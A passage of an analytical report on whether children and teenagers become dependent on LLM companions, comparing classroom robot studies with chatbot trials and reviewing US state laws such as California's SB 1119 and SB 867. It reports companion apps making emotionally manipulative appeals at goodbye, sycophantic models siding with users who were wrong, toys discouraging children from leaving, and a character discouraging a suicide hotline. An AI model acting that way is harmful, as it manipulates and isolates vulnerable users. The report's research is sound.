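In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people stop using chatbots. They recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States through a website for paid research and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and detected messages that participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

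People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who did not, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

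Practical tasks were the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of the participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is therefore evidence that even a chatbot used for recipes and emails can displace some contact with other people, but it provides little evidence about attachment because the participants did not have AI companions.

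In the study by Zhao and colleagues, heavy users benefited no more from stopping than light users did. If minutes per day caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines. The finding on heavy users weakens the case that time spent made the heavy users in the ChatGPT trial lonelier, though Zhao and colleagues relied on people's own estimates of their daily use.

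Going without AI had no significant effect on participants' emotional state, so there was no sign of widespread withdrawal. But everyone who took part had agreed beforehand to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and people who depended on a chatbot, who were the most likely to suffer withdrawal, might well have refused. Among those who completed the two weeks, 19% broke the rules at some point. The participants also knew what they were giving up and may have planned how to fill the time, which a child whose companion suddenly disappears can't do.

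Companies have removed or altered companions with much less care. In February 2023, the company behind Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play, and many users complained that a partner they loved had turned cold. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again within days, but later retired it. In *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), Boles reports on a more recent study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality.

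In these cases, users still had a chatbot that would talk to them at any hour, and GPT-5 could do almost everything that GPT-4o could. People who only wanted conversation or help with their work had little reason to mourn. Those who did mourn apparently wanted one particular companion and would not accept a substitute. Their grief is some of the strongest evidence that people can value a chatbot for more than the service it provides. Researchers could test children's attachment in a similar way by offering them an identical robot with no memory.

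As with the Moxie videos, we can't tell from public complaints how many people feel this way, and some of these users were angry about a product they had paid for. Most were adults. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and their companions, and found that platform changes and service interruptions, along with memory and role-play, were among the things that affected users' control over these relationships. Character.AI's restrictions on minors took a companion away from many teenagers at around the same time, and interviews with them over the following months would be better evidence than their posts.

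### Fading by one measure and lasting by another

Interest in classroom robots usually fell within a few weeks, but the studies that followed the same chatbot users over time show no consistent pattern.

| Study | People | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku trial | Mostly students | 3 weeks | Signs of a relationship declined |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | Enjoyment of warm chatbots fell a little; sadness at parting rose |
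| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Use stayed close to the required minimum |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults | 12 months | Average social use stayed level |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 adult companion users | About 12 months | A quarter stopped; companionship became more common among the rest |
| Two surveys of adolescents | 3,843, aged 13 on average | Two waves | Share dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% |

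Adults' enjoyment of a friendly chatbot fades weakly as the novelty wears off, as children's does with robots, even though the chatbot can talk about anything. They also feel less understood by it as the weeks pass. But their sadness at losing it was highest at the end of the month, when they liked the warm chatbots less than they had at the start. Fondness for robots also often outlasted use, but the Luka children were mostly content to leave theirs on a shelf. Some of Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted more of a chatbot that they were enjoying less, which is a better reason for concern.

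Whether use fades or deepens depends heavily on the user. Many people try a chatbot for company and leave, while others come to use it more, so average use can stay steady even as individual use changes. Among adults who have used a companion app for months, most still use it a year later, and more of them describe it as company than before. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a similar progression from interviews with 18 users, whose emotional reliance could deepen in stages, as it does between people. All 18 were still using a companion, so the interviews could not include anyone who had tired of one.

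Even the users who stay have not clearly formed an attachment in the strict sense. A review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, described in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), found meaningful bonds but no adequate proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. The trials measured sadness at parting and a wish for more, but did not test whether people turned to the chatbot first when frightened or ill.

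## Which conditions of the robot studies hold for LLM companions?

The robot trials took place under conditions that few LLM companions share. A class usually had the robot for a break or a lesson, with friends around and an adult nearby, and the researchers removed it when the trial ended. The results apply to a chatbot on a teenager's phone only if the same causes operate there. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so most of the evidence is indirect. Changing a condition can also affect interest and dependence differently. Unlimited access, for example, may bore most children sooner but let a few rely on the chatbot every night.

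### When, where and with whom

Children had little time with school robots. Robovie's fifth-grade class shared 16 hours with it over two months, whereas a child with a phone can open a chatbot at any hour. Even AI toys that limit use can allow much more time than the class had. A Common Sense Media (2026) risk assessment found some that capped free use at 30 hours a month, so one child could reach three times the old ten-hour barrier in a month.

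Because children can use an LLM companion for more hours than a classroom robot, its novelty should wear off sooner. But they can also turn to it when upset, even at midnight, which they could not do with a robot in a school corridor. Home trials suggest that constant access does not determine how long interest lasts. Most children with their own Cozmo robot lost interest or used it only on and off. In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, by contrast, 16 of the 19 guardians whose autistic child kept the robot reported daily or near-daily use during the eight-week trial, and the children may have had it for up to three months before that. This is weak evidence that interest lasted, because the researchers had no usage logs and had asked these families to carry on as usual.

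School robots also drew crowds, and some children may have lost interest early because the crowd left. That reason doesn't apply to a child alone with a phone, though the Cozmo children lost interest without a crowd.

Privacy may matter more for what people are willing to say. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle (2007) recalls that some students in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to be alone with Eliza, a simple program that turned their statements into questions. She thought they confided in it because they did not trust the people who would have understood them. These were university students, however, and no trial has compared children using the same companion alone and with other people present.

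Sharkey and Sharkey pointed out in *The crying shame of robot nannies* that early robot experiments with children had been short, limited in daily exposure, and mostly supervised by adults. Trials of LLM robots have kept some of that supervision. Antony and colleagues checked every story that ELLA told, and parents recorded being present at 42 sessions. One father told his son to focus and repeated the robot's question to him.

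Commercial toys may come with less oversight. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the Public Interest Research Group, a US consumer organisation, found few parental controls in some AI toys. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), a spokesperson for Curio, which makes the plush alien Grem, replies to criticism of AI toys by saying the company designs its products around parents' permission and control. A teenager may use a chatbot on a phone with no adult involved.

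Less supervision could shorten use or prolong it. Parents prompted about twice as many ELLA sessions as the children started themselves, so some children would probably have stopped sooner without the prompts. But an absent parent can't end a session that has gone on too long, or notice that a child has begun to confide in a toy. The lack of prompting probably matters more for preschoolers and the lack of oversight more for teenagers, though no study has measured either effect.

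### What the machine can do

Most school robots followed a script, while an LLM can keep producing new conversation. This difference weakens the comparison most clearly, because toddlers lost interest in QRIO when it repeated itself and regained interest when its behavior became varied again. But new material does not prevent every decline. Some children became less excited about ELLA once they knew the structure of its stories, and adults' enjoyment of a warm chatbot fell slightly over a month. Open-ended conversation should therefore slow the loss of interest, but nobody has measured by how much in children.

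It also changes what a child can use the machine for. A girl could not, for example, ask Cozmo what to do about a quarrel with her best friend.

Few robots in the school trials had memory, but some LLM companions now do. In the Dutch experiments, memory slowed the fall in closeness to a robot, while for adults using a chatbot it mattered much less than warmth. Memory can also fail. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran an LLM-powered coffee robot in a university building for 12 days. The robot recognised returning customers by the email address they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to identify them from video. A toy shared by siblings could similarly use the wrong child's memories, while a personal account on a phone mostly avoids this problem. Pineda and colleagues add that LLM agents can lose track of context across several sessions.

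The effect of a physical body is harder to predict. Toddlers hugged QRIO and put a blanket over it, which they could not do with an app. In a study that Sharkey and Sharkey describe, preschoolers mistreated a stuffed dog 184 times but Sony's robot dog AIBO only 39 times, although they described the two in similar terms. Both toys had bodies, so the comparison shows the effect of a toy that moves and responds, not the effect of a body compared with a screen. A robot also needs charging and often stays in one place, while people carry their phones with them. In the Dutch language lessons, children's attention fell about as much with a robot as with a tablet alone, so a body may make little difference to how fast interest fades. That result doesn't show whether a body deepens a bond. AI toys combine a body with open-ended conversation, but the home trials of LLM robots have lasted only about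 a week.

Age is a larger gap in the evidence, and it makes the school trials a poor guide to the children who confide in AI most. The children in those trials were mostly 13 or younger, whereas among children who use AI, 16- and 17-year-olds are the most likely to have discussed their feelings with it. Fifteen-year-olds were less likely than younger children to think the robot Robovie had feelings, but about as likely as nine-year-olds to say they might go to it for comfort. Teenagers may also want a confidant for reasons nine-year-olds do not yet have, such as a first relationship.

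### Who benefits when a child stays?

Researchers also wanted children to keep coming back, and Kanda's team rationed Robovie's secrets to encourage this. But the team earned nothing from extra play, and the trial had an end date. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their owners have a reason to keep users for longer.

Some companies also sell subscriptions for their AI toys, and Common Sense Media warns that these subscriptions tie a child's attachment to continued payment. It tested Grem, Bondu (a stuffed dinosaur) and Miko 3 (a robot), using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and concluded that the toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design. The tests examined the products and did not follow children over time, so they are better evidence of what the toys encourage than of how attached children become.

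In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson expected companies to undersell their robots' abilities for fear of liability. Some current marketing is bolder. According to Education Week, Bondu tells buyers on its website to "say goodbye to screens".

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. School robots could praise a child, but most could not take the child's side in a quarrel because they could not understand the child's description of it.

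Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 then-current models. One set of prompts contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases on average.

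They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more certain that they were right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, than people who talked to the other version. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again.

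A sycophantic companion could therefore encourage dependence by giving the user a reason to come back and by making the user less inclined to make up with a friend. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants, so their study is good evidence of a short-term effect. But they measured intentions after a brief exchange, not dependence, and they did not study children. Flattery may also become less appealing over time, since adults in the month-long trial liked a moderately warm chatbot better than the warmest one.

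### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users who are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. An app can use a farewell to detect that the user is about to leave.

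The researchers then tested six popular apps, holding 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a prewritten goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it hinted at something worth staying for or described physically holding the user back.

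| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app, lowers the average to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues also describe the goodbyes as real in their abstract, although an LLM played the users. The audit is still good evidence that these replies were common in some apps. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without such a reply.

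To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five appeals from the audit. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four appeals had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the neutral farewell.

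Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint about one more thing, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after an appeal. Greater enjoyment of the conversation did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had replied to an appeal. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not seem to need an established bond.

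The pushier appeals may drive users away. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. The hint, which had held people longest, scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell.

All participants were adults, and each saw only one appeal. An extra minute and a half is also far from dependence. Still, there is some reason to think curiosity would work on children, because Robovie's secrets became a craze in the classroom. Robovie rewarded children who had stayed longer, but the trial reports do not describe it pleading with them to stay.

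AI toys may already respond to goodbyes in a similar way. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) reported on AI toys for PIRG's research arm, which tested four, according to Moneywise. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. This finding shows that toys can do this, but not how often they do or whether a child would stay.

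### The case that children will tire

Several causes of the decline remain despite better technology. Speech recognition still fails, as ELLA's did in noisy homes. Friends and games still compete for a child's time, and children still learn what a machine can't do. De Freitas and colleagues also note that many companion apps lose many of their users over time.

Some roboticists think children learn a machine's limits quickly. Feil-Seifer and Matarić found that children aged 5 to 15 soon recognise that a robot is less socially intelligent than a person. Movellan, who worked on the QRIO study, thought any child older than nine months could judge a robot's limits within minutes. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) reply to these critics in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* that a child can bond with a robot without thinking it socially competent, because people readily treat things that move and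 respond as if they were alive.

An experiment by Turkle and colleagues supports the Sharkeys. Thirty children aged 5 to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the list of instructions on a computer screen. Within minutes, the children were treating Cog as a playmate again and competing for its attention. Similarly, in most of the experiments with Nao, being honest with children about the robot left them feeling just as close to it. But the children had only just met Cog, so novelty may have contributed to their response. Hearing an explanation also differs from spending weeks with a machine that keeps making the same mistakes.

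Competition from other activities is the strongest part of this case, but it applies little to a child who has few other activities. High churn is also limited as evidence, because an app can lose most of its users and still keep the ones who rely on it.

### The case that responsive machines deepen attachment

Turkle argues that children become attached to machines that prompt them to give care. A Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, needed feeding and cleaning and would die if neglected, whereas a teddy bear has only the needs that a child imagines.

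Her most relevant evidence concerns Furby, a furry toy that at first spoke an invented language and gradually switched to English. Thirty primary-school children each took one home. Most bonded with it and believed they had taught it English. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

Each child apparently valued one particular toy, as some adults valued GPT-4o, but a child might also refuse a new copy of an old teddy bear. One nine-year-old found it comforting to talk to her Furby, but Turkle does not report whether the children sought out their toys when frightened or how long their feelings lasted. She also quotes an 11-year-old who said, after playing with Cog, that she could never get tired of it, but pupils might have said the same about Robovie on its first day in the corridor.

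Turkle also objects on moral grounds that a robot can't return a child's affection. According to the engineering society ASME, she thinks people like the idea of robot companions because they offer constant attention without judgment or demands. Her moral objection could be right even if every child lost interest within a month, so whether the relationship is authentic tells us little about how long it will last.

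Sharkey and Sharkey predicted that babies and children up to the age of five would find it easier to believe that robots had minds as robots got better at recognising speech, touch and facial expressions. But a good carer also has to understand why a child is upset. A child who has lost a toy and a child who has suffered abuse may both cry, but they need very different responses. They predicted that a young child left mostly in the care of a robot that often responded wrongly would at best form an insecure attachment and could develop an attachment disorder.

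An LLM companion can prompt a child to say what is wrong and use the answer in its reply, which makes a badly misjudged response less likely. The reply still can't account for things nobody has mentioned, such as an argument between the child's parents the night before. But a companion that responds to what children tell it also gives them a better reason to turn to it for comfort.

Bryson mainly replies that the Sharkeys describe an extreme case. She argues that parents would use robots much as they use television, to free some of their attention while staying close enough to deal with an emergency, and that a robot might give some children stability and comfort. Other critics doubted that children would become attached to a robot while people were also around.

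The Sharkeys answer that they chose the extreme case on purpose, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work back to find where the problem began. They also accept a critic's suggestion that parents might start with strict limits and gradually leave more of the childcare to the robot. Another commentator, Melson, argues that robots could reduce the time children spend with people without replacing a carer. Child advocates now make a similar point about AI toys, and OPB quotes a warning that the toys could displace human interaction.

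For LLM companions, Melson's milder claim matters more than the extreme one. The withdrawal trial with autistic children comes closest to testing it. Average social motivation rose among the children who gave up the robot and fell among those who kept it. But *Engagement Is Not Transfer* treats displacement as a hypothesis, because nobody measured how the children spent their time.

Of the 18 guardians whose child gave up the robot, 11 said they did more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine reported more television or tablet use. The trial can't show whether the guardians made a special effort because they knew the robot was gone, or whether the robot had been taking up time they would otherwise have spent with their child, as Melson would expect.

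Bryson also warns that some children may come to prefer machines because machines are more predictable than people. This would fit the results of that trial. An LLM's wording varies more than a scripted robot's, but it can be just as reliably patient. A child who finds other children tiring might value that patience for much longer than a set of jokes.

### Which robot findings carry over?

| Condition | School robots | LLM companions | Likely effect of the change | Evidence |
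|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Breaks and lessons | Often any hour | Novelty fades sooner, but a child can seek comfort at any time | Weak; home robots gave mixed results |
| Company | Often shared with classmates | Often private | Less influence from friends; easier to confide | Weak |
| Supervision | Adults usually nearby | Often little for teenagers | Fewer prompts to use it, but fewer limits | Not tested directly |
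| Conversation | Mostly scripted | Open-ended | Interest fades more slowly | Moderate in adults; only brief trials with children |
| Memory | Rare | Available in some products | Closeness lasts somewhat longer | Moderate for robots; weak for chatbots |
| Body | Physical robot | Screen, toy or robot | Unclear | Weak |
| Age | Mostly 13 or younger | Teenagers confide most | Unclear | Hardly any long-term evidence on teenagers |
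| Aims | Research, with an end date | Usually commercial | More reasons to return and more pressure to stay | Good for short-term effects in adults; untested in children |

Children's early excitement will probably fade with LLM companions too, since it faded in the school trials and adults' enjoyment of a warm chatbot also fell. Other activities will still draw many children away. The robot studies also found that children can feel close to a machine they know has no feelings. This should hold for LLM companions, because it does not depend on the robots' limited repertoire.

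The speed of the decline does not carry over to LLM companions. Crowds thinned within two or three weeks around robots that could say little and were shared by many children. A private companion with open-ended conversation may hold a child's interest for much longer. The Luka families are also a poor guide to how easily children will give up a companion, because Luka mostly sat on a shelf, while an app can respond to a goodbye by asking the child to stay.

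Researchers have not answered the questions that matter most for dependence. They have not established whether children who can reach a companion at any hour come to rely on it for comfort, or whether sycophancy and messages urging them to stay when they say goodbye affect them over months. They also have not followed enough teenagers to know whether those who confide in a companion most will lose interest in it.

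## Which safeguards address the conditions that sustain dependence?

According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), eleven US states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and California added two more in September. Several of these laws address features that distinguish LLM companions from classroom robots, such as access at any hour and replies that urge the child to stay.

| Rule | Main terms for children | Status in December 2026 |
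|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | In force, but SB 1119 deletes its duties towards minors |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Time limits, memory off by default, no claims of emotion, parental controls | Signed 10 September 2026; these duties start 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 867 | No sale or manufacture of toys containing companion chatbots | Signed 10 September 2026; expires 1 January 2031 |
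| Washington HB 2225 | Hourly reminders; limits on manipulative ways of keeping users | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | No simulated romantic interest or emotional dependence | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

California's three-hourly reminder for known minors seems likely to lapse six months before its replacement begins. The new law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), removes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the removal, and most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

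Congress has passed nothing comparable. In August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They conflict with a House package that several senators call "toothless". In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). The federal bill closest to the subject of dependence is the SAFE KIDS Act, whose sponsor warned of "unhealthy emotional dependence" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*).

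### Limiting access

Character.AI went further than most of these laws. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit as the date approached.

Press reports in the following weeks described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes. Like the Moxie videos, these reports are evidence that some young users cared a great deal, but they don't show what those users did next. A 15-year-old who lost her favourite character might have seen more of her friends, or she might have opened ChatGPT the same evening. Character.AI's records could help answer this, because they would show how much each teenager had used the app and whether they came back for the remaining features.

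A ban on one app, or on apps sold as companions, also misses assistants such as ChatGPT, which far more children use. California's broader definition covers an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. That breadth is an advantage in addressing dependence, though Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that such definitions may take in more systems than companies expect.

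By default, SB 1119 lets a child use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots combined, but a child who reaches it can switch to a competitor's.

A limit of two hours a day is also high. A child who used all of it would reach the roboticists' old ten-hour barrier on the fifth day. Even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged far less, and a girl who confides in a chatbot for half an hour every night would never reach the limit. But a boy who spends two hours revising chemistry with the chatbot might be unable to use it when he wants to talk later that evening.

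In the best evidence on cutting use, the experiment in which adults gave up AI for two weeks, heavy users benefited no more than light users did. That gives little support to a rule that affects only the heaviest use. The law's default ban on push notifications is easier to defend. Notifications can call a child back to a companion at ten at night, which a robot in a school corridor could not do, and the child loses very little when they are turned off. The ban's effect on children's use of companions is still unknown.

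Rules elsewhere limit access mainly to protect children from harmful content. Industry codes that Australia's eSafety regulator registered in 2025 require companion services to keep children away from sexual and self-harm material. This may protect children without changing how much they rely on a chatbot.

### Banning the toys

California's SB 867 bans making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a product made or marketed for play by children under 16. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, justifies the pause partly by citing toys that discuss sexually explicit topics at length. Federal regulators are unlikely to address emotional harm. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has said its authority does not extend to psychological risks, according to Crowell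 & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026).

Very little evidence supports California's proposed ban on toys with companion chatbots as a measure against dependence. The home trials of LLM robots lasted about a week, too short to show whether such toys make young children dependent. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the Reason Foundation argues that the bill would deny children technology that might benefit them. The storytelling robot ELLA might be one example.

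A temporary ban makes more sense if researchers use the time to study how the toys affect children. But SB 867 has no exemption for research, and it covers making a toy as well as selling one. Read literally, it could stop a Californian university from building a robot like ELLA and studying children's use of it for six months, which could leave the state with little more evidence in 2031 than it has now.

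The ban also doesn't remove toys that children already have, because it prohibits possession only with intent to sell or exchange. Those children may face a different problem if a company that can no longer sell its toy stops paying for the servers the toy needs to work.

### Reminders that the companion is a machine

Every state law in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires reminders that the user is talking to AI. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require them every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them at the same interval, but only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors.

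Few children will see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous conversation. Even an hourly reminder would miss most of the use that surveys and trials describe. SB 1119 sets no specific interval and requires only that the notice recur "periodically during extended interactions" in language suited to a child.

More frequent reminders might not help much either. Being honest with children about Nao mostly left them feeling just as close to it, except in the experiment where the robot described its own limits. A reminder from the companion itself may therefore work better than a banner at the top of the screen, and this would be simple to test. But these experiments lasted one session, and a child who sees the same notice every day may learn to ignore it.

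Reminders are easy to provide, though, and a young child has a right to know what she is talking to, whether or not knowing changes how she feels.

### Changing what the companion remembers and says

SB 1119 also switches off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones. The rule exempts information the system needs to keep a child safe or to apply the child's preferences. The rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Companies may store conversations for these teenagers to reopen, and may apparently leave memory on by default if they have controls that stop it from weakening their safety measures.

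The evidence for this rule is mixed, since memory helped keep children close to the robot Hero but did not make a chatbot more engaging for adults. The strictest version of the rule also applies to younger children, although 16- and 17-year-olds discuss their feelings with AI most often. If a chatbot has no memory, a child who tells it about a sick grandparent on Monday has to explain again on Tuesday, which might annoy her or might lead her to talk to someone who remembers.

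The evidence is better for the rules on what a companion may say. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, that it understands the child because of a special relationship, or that it is romantically interested. It must not flatter the child excessively or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. The warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues behaved in many of these ways, and they led slightly more adults to grow sadder at parting while enjoying the chatbot less. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made adults less willing to make up with someone after a quarrel.

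Neither study involved children or measured dependence directly, but they show that changing a chatbot's manner changes how people respond to it. No one has shown the same for reminders or time limits. Users also seem to lose little when a chatbot is less warm, because the adults found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful. A few children may miss the affection, but a chatbot can be patient and kind without saying that it loves them.

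SB 1119 also forbids a companion to discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return frequently. This would clearly cover a character that complains about being left. It less clearly covers a companion that mentions one more thing it wants to say, so a narrow reading would permit the appeal that kept adults longest in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

Washington's law restricts techniques such as asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, but only where they distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove if the problem is only that a child cannot stop using a companion.

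California requires companies to have an independent child safety audit by 2029, and the auditor must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards worked. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which may include many makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit. The law's definition of harm refers to severe emotional harm "to a reasonable child". This may exclude some of the children most affected by dependence, who may be few and not typical.

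### Bringing parents back in

Adults were nearby in almost every robot trial, and SB 1119 is meant to restore some of that supervision. A parent with a linked account can change each default and can shut off access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. Companies are already building similar products. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reports that the company would try to enrol young users automatically.

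The value of parental controls depends on which parents use them. The parents of children who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to seem unlikely to be the first to link an account, so those children will have to rely mostly on the default settings for protection.

Alerts to parents can fail for technical reasons too. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result is a reason not to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a child is safe. Alerts that work also have a drawback, because a teenager who thinks her mother will hear about a conversation may not have it, or may have it on an app without parental controls.

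A parent would also learn little about dependence from a daily total of minutes. The parents in the study by Xu and colleagues learned more by being within earshot, and even a well-designed settings page is unlikely to replace that.

### Planning the end

A child can lose a companion because the child's access ends or because the company shuts down. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said the app was still running and it hoped to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. It said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer. Users could export their data and follow a link to sources of support, and paying subscribers could expect advance notice of changes to their features. The company did not promise a minimum notice period before a shutdown or a planned goodbye.

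Even a sale could pass users' private chats to the buyer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states, Washington, D.C. and a Justice Department official asked the court for an ombudsman to advise on whether users' data could be sold with the other assets. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. According to Brinsa, one bidder offered $10 million for a package that included the chat histories, which may contain what teenagers told the app before it barred them. California's ban on selling children's chatbot data does not take effect until July 2027.

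SB 1119 has no rule about closing a service. Under draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025, providers would give advance notice before taking such a service offline. They would also let users of emotional companions leave easily and remind users to pause after two hours.

Advance notice would not make a child less dependent, but it could make the loss easier. Character.AI gradually lowered its time limit in 2025, which was closer to the Luka children's slow loss of interest than to the sudden end that Moxie's owners feared. It is harder to say whether a formal goodbye helps, because the adults who said goodbye in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had chosen to, and the sadder ones were probably more likely to want a farewell. Researchers who lend robots to families have to take them back anyway, so they could randomly give some children a week's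 warning and a farewell and others the usual collection, then phone the parents two weeks later.

### The case for leaving access open

Some children have few people to talk to, and a companion may be better than nobody. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and age verification on similar grounds. She warns that legislators are copying ineffective social media rules and cutting children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that he feared could end up banning young people from using these tools at all.

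Critics usually reply that companies have not earned that trust. Character.AI said its platform was safe for children aged 13 and over, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding a character that took offence when a tester wanted help from humans and discouraged contact with a suicide hotline. Isolated children especially should not encounter such a character. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) cites the company as a reason to prefer legal duties to voluntary promises.

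A second reply is that a companion may comfort a lonely child in the evening without making the child any less lonely. In randomised trials, a few weeks with a companion did not make adults or students less lonely. The comfort is still worth something, especially to a teenager who can't safely discuss his sexuality at home.

On present evidence, rules on what a companion may say are probably better than a ban. They keep the comfort available and target the feature with the best evidence behind it. The argument for a ban is strongest where a company can't or won't make its product follow those rules, and for the youngest children, who have the least to gain from a confidant and can't manage their own settings. OpenAI supported SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company praised it for keeping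 "continued access to useful AI tools". A company's support doesn't prove that a law is weak, but most users wouldn't notice a limit of two hours a day.

### What schools could record

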